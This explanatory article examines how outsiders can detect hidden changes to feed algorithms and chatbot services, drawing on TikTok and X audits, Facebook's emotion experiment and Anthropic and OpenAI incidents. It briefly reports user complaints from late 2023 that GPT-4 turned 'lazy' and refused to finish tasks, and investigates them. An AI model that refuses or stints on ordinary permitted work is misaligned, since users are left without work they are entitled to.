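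The team also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their side. This is weak support because the survey covered a year in which the Republican candidate won the presidency, and a feed that simply followed the news could have left the same impression. The researchers say they cannot tell whether anyone intended the tilt. They had planned to continue until after the January 2025 inauguration but had to stop because TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November.

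### AI agents that behave the same way

The TikTok study varied what accounts watched. Platforms may also react to a user's age, gender or location, but real people who differ in these traits usually behave differently too. If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old get different feeds, the platform may be responding to their ages or only to what they like.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separated the two on X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas, each with a background and political outlook based on census and survey data. They used the language model GPT-4o to determine whether a persona would like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

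Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty had a profile that matched the persona, and three other groups of 20 gave X a different age, gender or location. The age came from the birth date given at sign-up, while X would have had to infer gender from the display name and location from the internet address. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same for all 80, so an account registered to a 25-year-old might judge posts as if it belonged to a 55-year-old.

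The 1,120 accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024 and recorded over 200,000 post views. They spent half their sessions on the "For You" feed, whose posts X's algorithm selects, and half on the chronological "Following" feed.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Approximate share of For You feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% |
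| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% |

These averages hide large differences between users. For left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common in For You than in Following, but for right-leaning personas there was no clear difference. Right-leaning posts were more common in For You for both groups, while left-leaning posts were 17% less common there for right-leaning personas.

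Users of X can make this comparison on their own accounts because they have access to both feeds. If posts were independent, classifying about 1,800 from each feed would be enough to reliably detect the average increase in right-leaning posts.

However, the Following feed is not a neutral baseline. GPT-4o chose whom to follow from X's suggested accounts, and right-leaning posts were already more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in the resulting Following feeds. For You also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking. The test accounts were new and active just after an election, so long-standing users may see something different.

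Changing the age, gender or location made little difference on average. Of 18 comparisons across all personas, two were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Tests that combined the persona-level results found some effect on every type of content.

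X's software therefore seemed to respond to these traits, but in opposite directions for different personas, so the effects largely cancelled out in the average. About half of the 26 results are probably false alarms, and it is impossible to tell which ones from the data. With only 20 accounts per group, a comparison within one persona can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Morosini and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

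### Experiments on real users of X

Test accounts can show what a platform recommends, but not how the recommendations affect people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied these effects without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to the For You or Following feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used.

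| Outcome | Change after switching from chronological to algorithmic | Change after switching from algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Calling the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
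| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

Among people who switched to the algorithm, an overall index of political views moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). About 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, just enough to reliably detect an effect of that size. Three times as many had started on the algorithmic feed, so a small sample probably does not explain why turning the algorithm off had no clear effect. Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see after they turn it off.

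These results are causal because participants were randomly assigned to a feed. The effect of turning the algorithm on applies most directly to the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users. Neither switch significantly changed people's party identification or their hostility towards the other party.

The participants knew which feed they were using but, like the players in Activision's test, could not see how it affected them. A 5.5-point change means that, on balance, about one person in 18 gave a different answer about the Trump investigations.

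The experiment does not show that X intended this effect. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used data from Twitter's own experiment, which kept a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Elon Musk did not buy the company until 2022, so his ownership cannot be the only reason for the tilt.

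*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), another randomized study, reached a more favourable result on news. It found that the algorithmic feed contained less news than the chronological one, but that this news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. Restricting people to one feed for a week changed their behaviour but had little effect on their overall perceptions of the platform.

A platform that wanted to change political feelings could probably do so fairly quickly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of real X users for a week. Showing fewer of these posts changed users' feelings towards political opponents by more than two points on a 100-point scale, according to Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology. The researchers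 equate this to about three years of ordinary change. They designed the ranking themselves, so the result is not evidence of what X's own algorithm does.

### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook tested how a feed affected the emotions of 689,003 people, without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the experiment as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

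Facebook's software randomly left posts containing positive words out of some people's feeds. Each time a person loaded their feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out. The software did the same with posts containing negative words for other people, and it left a similar share of posts out of two control groups' feeds regardless of emotion.

In Facebook's experiment, people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, by 0.1 percentage points, and people who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points. Both effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect that small, and Facebook's had about 155,000.

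No participant could have noticed this. They wrote about 200 words each that week on average, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points is a fifth of a word. They couldn't have noticed the missing posts either, because Facebook's feed always left out many posts, and one that was missing in the morning might appear in the afternoon. Because participants were randomly assigned, the change in their wording can be attributed to the altered feeds, but such a small change is weak evidence about anyone's mood.

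The publication caused a dispute about consent. Facebook relied on the data policy that users accept when they join. The journal's editor wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook did not have to follow the usual US rules for research on people, but that its practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Platforms can also run hidden tests on safety features. *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reports that US senators questioned TikTok in August 2026 about an experiment that held back a safety feature of its algorithm. A teenager who died by suicide was reportedly part of the test. One case cannot show whether the feature would have made a difference, and outsiders cannot compare the groups without TikTok's record of which users were in each.

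### The jump in engagement with Elon Musk's posts

When outsiders suspect that a platform has already changed its algorithm, they often have only public counts of views and likes. Graham and Andrejevic used such counts to look for a change on X during the 2024 election campaign. They compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts from January to October.

Engagement with Musk's posts on X rose suddenly on 13 July, the day he endorsed Trump. Views rose by 138%, likes by 186% and retweets by 238%, far more than for the other accounts in the analysis. The analysis covered more than 56,000 posts, according to The Independent, so there is little doubt that engagement jumped.

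The timing does not show why engagement with Musk's posts rose. A gunman tried to assassinate Trump the same day, and Musk's endorsement of Trump was major news, so people had plenty of reasons to read and share his posts even if nobody had touched the algorithm. Comparison accounts can reveal a surge of interest that affects everyone equally, but they cannot rule out a surge specific to X's owner after he endorsed Trump. More posts would not have solved the problem, because these events happened only once.

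The report's abstract, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, describes a shift in engagement for all the accounts examined. A surge of public interest would explain that at least as well as a change made for Musk's benefit. The researchers wrote that the pattern "may indicate" an algorithmic shift, and Tech Policy Press' *New research points to possible algorithmic bias on X* called the findings preliminary. Il Sole 24 Ore, however, presented the bias as fact in its headline, *The X algorithm rewarded Elon Musk and Republicans*.

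X's records of where the extra views came from would have helped explain the increase. If Musk's posts had gained as much in the chronological feed as in For You, public interest would be the likelier explanation. A gain mostly in For You would point to the algorithm, but not necessarily to a change in it. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, which ran 120 test accounts on X for six weeks during the election, found that the algorithm favoured a few very popular users regardless of the test account's politics. An algorithm like that can turn a moderate rise in interest into a large rise in views with no change to its code.

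Researchers would need X's record of changes to its ranking software in July 2024 to tell these explanations apart. Test accounts already running in June could have shown whether Musk's posts suddenly became more common in For You, but researchers can't set those up retroactively.

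## How distrust spreads without proof: TikTok's change of owner

On 22 January 2026, TikTok's US business passed to a new company with mostly American owners, some of them allies of President Trump. Three days later the app broke down. Many users concluded that the new owners were censoring them, and within a day the governor of California announced a review. A power failure probably explains most of what people saw, but TikTok had no quick way to prove it.

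### The outage and the accusation

Four months before the outage, a commentary on the technology site Techdirt (2025) had already warned that rich allies of Trump would buy the app and fill it with right-wing propaganda. According to the technology analyst Ben Evans (2026), Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15%, and TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept 19.9%. Oracle's Larry Ellison is a close ally of Trump. Evans adds that 43% of Americans aged 18 to 29 say they regularly get news on TikTok. After the change of owner, that was a reason to worry about the Ellison family, as it had been about the Chinese government.

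TikTok began to fail early on Sunday 25 January. Uploads stalled, comments did not load and some new videos showed zero views. Federal agents had recently shot and killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, so many users were trying to post about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The singer Billie Eilish wrote that "TikTok is silencing people", and the California state senator Scott Wiener said his view counts had plummeted, according to The Daily Beast's *Fleeing TikTokers Claim MAGA Makeover Is ‘Silencing’ Them*. One creator told PBS that his American followers could not see his video about Good's death.

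Other users could not send the word "Epstein" in a private message. The late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had been an embarrassment to Trump for months. The users saw a warning that the message might violate TikTok's guidelines and that the app had not sent it "to protect our community". That does not look like a server fault, and people who took it for censorship were reading the warning literally.

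On Monday 26 January the new company blamed a power outage at a partner's data center, and later a "cascading systems failure" that followed it. It said the zero view counts were a display error. The same day Governor Gavin Newsom announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law by censoring content critical of Trump. The Standard's *Californias Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing content critical of Trump* reported that Newsom's office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppression but did not elaborate. Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reported that the office told Politico it had tried to send "Epstein" in a message and received the warning.

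Oracle then acknowledged that the data center was its own. By 2 February TikTok had announced that service was back to normal and that the failure had affected tens of thousands of servers, according to PetaPixel's *After a Disastrous First Week, TikTok US Says its Service is Restored* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists Newsom's announcement of a review but no later step.

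### One extra message

The governor's office had shown that TikTok blocked the word "Epstein", but it had not checked whether TikTok blocked other words. The Verge did, and TechYes (2026) reproduces its running coverage. The app also rejected many harmless one-word messages, such as "test", but it delivered sentences that contained Epstein's name. A ban on the name should have blocked those sentences and let the harmless words through. This controlled test took very little effort, and it made a targeted ban very unlikely.

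In *TikTok is investigating why some users can’t write ‘Epstein’ in messages*, Allyn (2026) reported that some users could send the name "Epstein" and others could not. TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was still looking for the cause.

Posts were harder to check, because someone whose political video has just failed may not be able to tell an outage from a ban on political videos. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, by Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics, therefore compared public posts that mentioned ICE, Pretti, Good, Trump or Epstein with posts about recipes and the Oscars. On 25 January, posts on all of these topics fell to almost zero. Mentions of ICE and the two shootings recovered about 24 hours later.

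| Complaint | What outsiders found | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok bans the name "Epstein" in messages | It also rejected "test", and delivered sentences with the name | The cause, and why it affected only some users |
| TikTok blocks posts about ICE and the shootings | Posts about recipes and the Oscars disappeared at the same time | Whether TikTok removed or hid a small number of posts |
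| The For You feed shows less politics | Total views fell for political and other videos alike, then began to recover | What individual users' feeds contained |

The comparison is good evidence against a broad ban, because anyone censoring criticism of ICE would have no reason to block recipes. It is much weaker evidence against narrower measures. Suppose TikTok had picked out one in fifty posts about ICE and cut their views by 90%. The people who made those posts would have lost most of their audience, but total views on the topic would have fallen by only 1.8%, far too little to notice in a week when the news was making interest in ICE rise and fall. Guinaudeau and colleagues say they cannot rule out this kind of selective suppression.

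### An audit that could have gone the other way

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, looked for hidden suppression in April, ten weeks after the sale. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three issues (ICE, Trump, and Israel and Palestine) and recorded the public counts on 2,753 videos every hour for almost four weeks. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

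When they pooled all the hourly readings, the two sides of the Israel and Palestine issue differed with a P value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. The P value was 0.81 when they gave each account a single value from the same data. A video's total at three o'clock is almost the same as its total at two, so the 173,050 readings on relevant videos held only about as much information as 960 separate videos. Those videos came from a few dozen accounts, and videos from the same account also resemble each other.

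Ibrahim and Girmay checked how badly the pooled test could mislead by randomly shuffling the political labels among the accounts, which removes any real link between politics and reach. The pooled test still showed a significant difference 95% of the time, while the account-level test did so about 4% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. An activist or reporter who collected hourly data in good faith and ran the obvious test would almost certainly have found apparent evidence of censorship, even if there was none.

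The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, and larger accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Most pro-Palestinian videos were in Arabic, which affects who watches them.

One difference remained at the account level, where anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos on the other side. Ibrahim and Girmay think people mistake an audience's enthusiasm for a sign that videos are being suppressed. That is plausible, since a creator whose viewers love a video may feel it deserved more viewers, but the study did not ask creators what they believed. A platform could also hold back posts because they provoke strong reactions.

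The study cannot rule out substantial steering. On Trump, its 95% confidence interval extends to a gap where a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Many of the January complaints were about ICE, but the study had only 11 accounts on that topic and could rule out almost nothing. It also has no data from before the sale, so even a clear gap would not have shown that the new owners caused it. Ibrahim and colleagues had already found that TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican during the 2024 election, under the old owners.

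### How creators diagnose a shadowban

Users call it *shadowbanning* when a platform shows their posts to fewer people without telling them. They cannot see the ranking software, so they work out their own explanations of it from what happens to their posts. Researchers call these explanations *folk theories*. Ibrahim and Girmay's review of this research cites interview studies in which users treated a gap in views between two similar posts as definitive proof. It also cites a representative US survey from 2022, in which the most common ways for users to diagnose their own shadowban were noticing a drop in likes, views and similar figures (44%) and checking from a second account (42%).

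View counts are a poor way to tell whether a platform has reduced a creator's reach, because they vary so much. Suppose about two thirds of a creator's videos get between a fifth and four and a half times the usual number of views. If the spread follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of hits, about 6% of videos will get less than a tenth of the usual number by chance. Someone who posts every day will have about two such videos a month. To reliably detect that a platform had halved their reach, this creator would need about 74 videos from before the change and 74 from after.

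A second account is a better way to check whether a post has vanished altogether, but it can't show that the software now recommends the post to half as many people. It could also mislead users during the January outage. The Daily Dot's *Gavin Newsom vows to investigate TikTok censoring Trump-critical posts amid platform issues* reports that American users' uploads were stuck "under review" while accounts abroad posted normally, and that this sustained the suspicion. But a data center failure in the US would produce the same difference.

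Folk theories are also hard to give up once a creator acts on them. Interviewers have found that some creators change what they post to test or evade a suspected penalty. If the creator in the example responds to a bad failure by avoiding a word or changing the hashtags, the next video has at least a 93% chance of doing better, because almost any video would. The change then seems to have worked, which seems to confirm that the penalty was real. A creator could test this by tossing a coin before each post to decide whether to use the suspect word and comparing the two sets after a few months, but few who make a living from their posts would knowingly put half of them at risk.

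Shadowbans do exist. Platforms openly limit the distribution of some "borderline" posts instead of removing them. One study that Ibrahim and Girmay cite tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. A creator who suspects a shadowban may therefore be right, but the evidence would usually look much the same without one.

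### From 10% to 96% on one incident

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that TikTok's new owners are suppressing criticism of ICE, then posts a video about ICE that gets no views. If this is three times as likely with suppression as without it, the odds of suppression rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so the user should now think there is a 25% chance of it. The failed post justifies more suspicion, but a fault is still the more likely explanation.

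Then the user reads about other failed posts. The posts failed in one outage, so most of the reports describe the same event. A user who treats each report as independent evidence of the same strength will wrongly triple the odds every time.

| Times the user counts the same incident | Belief in steering |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 96% |

The "Epstein" story spread this way. A post on X said that TikTok was blocking the word, Newsom shared a screenshot, and news outlets reported that the governor was investigating. Newsom's office ran its own test, but on the same faulty system, so it was bound to get the same kind of result. A reader could easily have seen the claim from a stranger, a celebrity account, a governor and a newspaper, and taken them for four separate sources. Corrections spread this way too. The Daily Dot and The Express Tribune's *Is TikTok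 DM blocking word Epstein in US?* both relied on The Verge's test to reject the rumour, so they add no further evidence.

The reports were also selective. People rarely post on X that a video about ICE uploaded normally, and a recipe video that failed to upload on 25 January was not news. Readers therefore saw many failed political posts and few of the cases that would have pointed to a general fault.

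The error from double counting persists after new evidence arrives. Suppose the finding that recipes disappeared too is ten times as likely under a fault as under political suppression. Someone who had counted the incident once would lower their estimate of the chance of suppression from 25% to about 3%, while someone who had counted it four times would go from 90% to 47%. Both have responded correctly to the new study, but they still disagree because one of them overcounted the older evidence.

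### When distrust is reasonable

The 10% at the start of the example was arbitrary, and some people had reason to start higher. For someone who started at 25%, the same failed video would raise belief to 50%.

The change of owner is one such ground. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told NPR that the law on TikTok had in effect let the president choose the new owners. It also reports that the Ellison family had already overhauled CBS to appeal to conservatives. This is evidence of motive, and it is more relevant to what the owners might do over several years than to what they did in their first weekend. The timing of the outage adds little, because moving a huge service to new management also makes faults more likely. A user who has already raised the prior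 because of the new owners should not also count the timing as a separate clue.

Proven cases elsewhere matter because they show that companies do such things and keep quiet about them. Nexon denied changing MapleStory's odds in the same month that it made some results impossible. The streaming site Twitch admitted in October 2024 that it had temporarily blocked signups from Israel and Palestine, as 404 Media noted in January 2025. A patent, such as the one Electronic Arts held on difficulty adjustment, is weaker evidence.

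TikTok has treated users differently before, in a way they could not see. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, reports that an experiment withheld a safety feature from roughly 10% of users. The feature was meant to stop the feed from repeatedly showing harmful subjects. The experiment predates the sale and had nothing to do with politics, but it became public only in August 2026, so users have more reason for suspicion now than they had in January.

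In January 2025, the official White House accounts on Facebook passed to the new administration, and 404 Media notes that people were outraged because Facebook seemed to be forcing them to follow Trump. Anyone who raises their prior for covert steering after every proven case but ignores false alarms like this one will end up too suspicious.

How much proof people need depends on what they plan to do. A campaigner who thinks there is a 10% chance of suppression can sensibly start posting on a second app, because that takes little effort and waiting for proof might take years. A state government that says it has "confirmed" suppression is stating a fact, and one blocked word was not enough evidence for that. Much of the distrust in January was a reasonable basis for taking precautions, but it didn't justify accusing TikTok of suppression.

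Some of the worry about privacy also had a basis. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) compared TikTok's privacy policies before and after the sale and found that the old policy limited other companies in the group to remote access to user data "as needed", while the new one dropped this limit. Other complaints were about older wording that people read because the owner had changed. EMARKETER's *TikTok uninstalls surge 150% after app’s US takeover* notes that language which alarmed users in January had already appeared in a version from August 2024.

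### What a denial is worth

TikTok said that its moderation rules had not changed, and in early February it said it had not changed its algorithm since the sale. Honest and dishonest companies would both say this. If 99% of honest platforms and 95% of dishonest ones would issue such a denial, a user who sees a 25% chance of steering should lower it only to about 24% after hearing one. Riot's denial of the loser's queue is weak evidence for the same reason, so users can reasonably give such statements little weight.

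The outage explanation was more useful because outsiders could check it. If a data center had lost power, videos on all subjects should have failed, users abroad should have had less trouble, and the missing views should have returned after the repair. Guinaudeau and colleagues confirmed the first prediction. They also point out that a historic winter storm was causing power cuts across the mid-Atlantic and the South that weekend, and that Oracle has data centers in the affected part of Virginia. A company inventing this excuse would have taken a considerable risk. The Verge noticed that Oracle's public status page listed no outage, which did not fit the explanation, but status pages are often incomplete, and Oracle had already admitted the failure by then.

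By 28 January, the commentator Elizabeth Nolan Brown found the company's account convincing, writing "Here's why I believe TikTok" in *TikTok Users Say They're Being Censored After New Owners Were Announced* (Brown, 2026). A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that young creators were still moving to a rival app, UpScrolled, in protest against the new owners.

Average daily removals of the TikTok app from 22 to 26 January were 130% higher than in the previous 30 days, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). These figures cannot show whether TikTok's explanation of the outage restored anyone's trust, because they end on the day TikTok first gave it. They also combine people who feared censorship with people who disliked the privacy policy or had an app that didn't work. Daily users rose by 2% over the same five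 days, so most people either trusted TikTok or did not mind enough to leave. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press recalled that users had flocked to the Chinese app RedNote a year earlier, in protest at a possible ban on TikTok, but that this did not last.

Guinaudeau and colleagues worry that false accusations could make real steering more attractive, an effect they call the "Suspect's Dividend". If 60% of users will believe that a platform favours the government whatever it does, a platform that really does so risks losing the trust of only the other 40%. The argument makes sense, but they offer no data for it. Accusations can also raise the risk of getting caught by prompting research, as the complaints did with their own study.

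Chander suggested that TikTok could show its neutrality by admitting academic researchers and by hiring respected liberals. Admitting researchers would be stronger evidence, because a platform that was steering would risk being caught. A dishonest company could hire a few liberals and keep them away from the ranking software. Guinaudeau told NPR that without more data from TikTok, outsiders might notice if it suddenly stopped showing politics altogether, but subtle changes were "nearly impossible to detect".

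The question will probably come up again, because the new company is due to retrain the algorithm on Americans' data. Retraining is likely to change what people see even if nobody has a political aim. Users who notice will be right that their feeds have changed, and TikTok will have to explain why when it can no longer say, as it did in February, that the algorithm hasn't changed.

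## Chatbots that change without notice

TikTok users who suspected censorship could at least point to their view counts. People who think a chatbot has got worse have only its answers as evidence, and these vary even when the company has changed nothing.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at the normal setting, halving the temperature makes them 69% and 31%, and near zero the software picks the more likely one almost every time. A different draw early in an answer can change the rest of it.

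Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that servers process many users' requests together, and that the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculations. When they repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages.

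The way companies set up their chatbots also makes answers vary. Most chatbots receive a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that users normally don't see. A chatbot with memory may draw on earlier chats, so two people who type the same question can get answers based on different information. The service may also route a question to one of several models, or let the model reason for longer before it answers.

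The user's own tasks change too. A programmer whose project has grown from 500 lines to 50,000 is giving the chatbot harder work. So when a chatbot seems to have gotten worse, the cause may be chance, harder tasks, a fault or a deliberate change, and the user can't tell which from ordinary use.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained of poor and inconsistent answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the trouble to three overlapping bugs:

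| Fault | When it began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Misconfigured servers made very unlikely tokens likely | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next token from consideration | 25 August | Poor answers that came and went, even with the same prompt |

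The first fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it more common. It affected 16% of requests in the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get a run of bad answers while another noticed nothing.

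Anthropic's own benchmarks missed the decline that users were reporting. The company says the tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to chats that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the first two bugs.

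An average score can easily hide a fault like this. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right, but only 70% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points, and reliably detecting that takes nearly 4 million answers from before the fault and as many from after. If 16% go there, the score falls by 1.6 points, and detecting that takes about 10,000 answers from each period. Even a user whose requests all went to the wrong servers would need about 290 from each period. The Thai characters were much easier to spot, because a working chatbot almost never puts them in an English answer.

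Many users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by reducing model quality at busy times. The company replied that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". Its account is specific and admits embarrassing mistakes, but outsiders could not check its percentages because they could not inspect the request logs.

### Claude Code in 2026

The next round of complaints involved deliberate changes as well as a bug. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen to some users. The change was not covert, since Anthropic explained it in a message inside the program. Most users kept the new default, and some complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

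On 26 March Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

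Users again noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but it could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems at first. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning had hidden the forgetting bug in most staff sessions. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing, and a 3% drop appeared on one test only when engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time.

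Each change affected different people at different times. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users' symptoms depended on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Pooling all the complaints would therefore have mixed three problems together, but sorting the complaints by date, version and idle time might have separated the problems.

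Users also had trouble measuring the decline. One user analyzed stored transcripts and concluded that Claude's "thinking depth" had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that a display change had kept reasoning out of the transcripts, so the user had probably mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But he also said that two changes in February would have affected the result. The user may therefore have detected a real change but misjudged its size.

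Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response and had cancelled their subscriptions. A company can cause that feeling without lying if it trusts tests that are too weak to detect the fault.

In August 2024, Anthropic answered similar complaints by saying that its initial investigation showed no widespread issues and that it had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or the systems running it (quoted in Willison, 2024). That may well have been true, but the company's first checks missed real problems in both 2025 and 2026, so a first check that finds nothing is fairly weak evidence that users were imagining things.

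### How users found ChatGPT's router

On 27 September 2025, an investigation posted on X reported that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The investigation relied on telemetry (technical data about the app's activity), according to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's account that is openly critical of OpenAI.

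Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". He said that ChatGPT might switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had described such routing in a blog post earlier that month as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and The Decoder noted that Turley's description was broader. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the feature off and that it was not clear when a switch had happened.

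A label in the telemetry revealed the switch, which comparing answers might never have confirmed. Even a single model should answer messages about grief differently from messages about spreadsheets, so that difference alone wouldn't show a switch. A user could have compared answers to many emotional messages from before and after the router was introduced, but only if they had saved the earlier ones.

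Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but this helps only users who already suspect a switch. Routing also happened message by message, so a user had to ask about the right message. The question "Which model are you?" is not emotional, so the default model might answer it and truthfully give its own name, even if another model had answered the previous message.

Some publicly announced changes still surprise people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it retired several older models and moved their existing chats to the closest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI announced this in its release notes (quoted in Willison, 2025), but anyone who had not read them could have opened an old chat and found that it sounded different.

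### The claim that GPT-4 slacked off in winter

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become "lazy" and was refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI said this "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

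The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task under two system prompts, one with a date in May and the other with a date in December. He collected 477 answers for each month. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, a difference of about 5% (P < 0.0000003), according to figures quoted by Willison. The researcher Ian Arawjo then tried to reproduce the result and found no statistically significant difference.

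A failed replication is informative only if its sample is large enough. Lynch's figures imply that the answers had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. Someone repeating the test would need about 140 answers for each month to reliably detect a 212-character difference. With 80 per month, they would miss a real difference of that size almost half the time.

Lynch's result does not prove the winter theory. The small P value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but if Lynch collected all the May answers first, a change in the service between the two batches could have produced the difference. Alternating between the months would have prevented this. The test also used only one task, and the date might not have the same effect on others. Even if the date did matter, answers that were 5% shorter would hardly explain refusals to finish a task, so the complaints may have had another cause.

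### Model equality testing

Lynch compared two versions of a prompt on one service. Researchers can use repeated answers in much the same way to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works well for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Many companies sell access to these models, and some cut costs by *quantizing* them, which means storing their numbers less precisely. The test has four steps:

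1. Choose a set of prompts. In their main simulations, the researchers used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens.
2. Run the original model and collect about ten answers per prompt. Collect the same number from the service, using the same settings. With 25 prompts, this gives 250 answers on each side.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. Add the average for pairs within the reference set to the average for pairs within the service's set, then subtract twice the average for mixed pairs.
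4. Find out how large the distance would be by chance. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test signals a difference.

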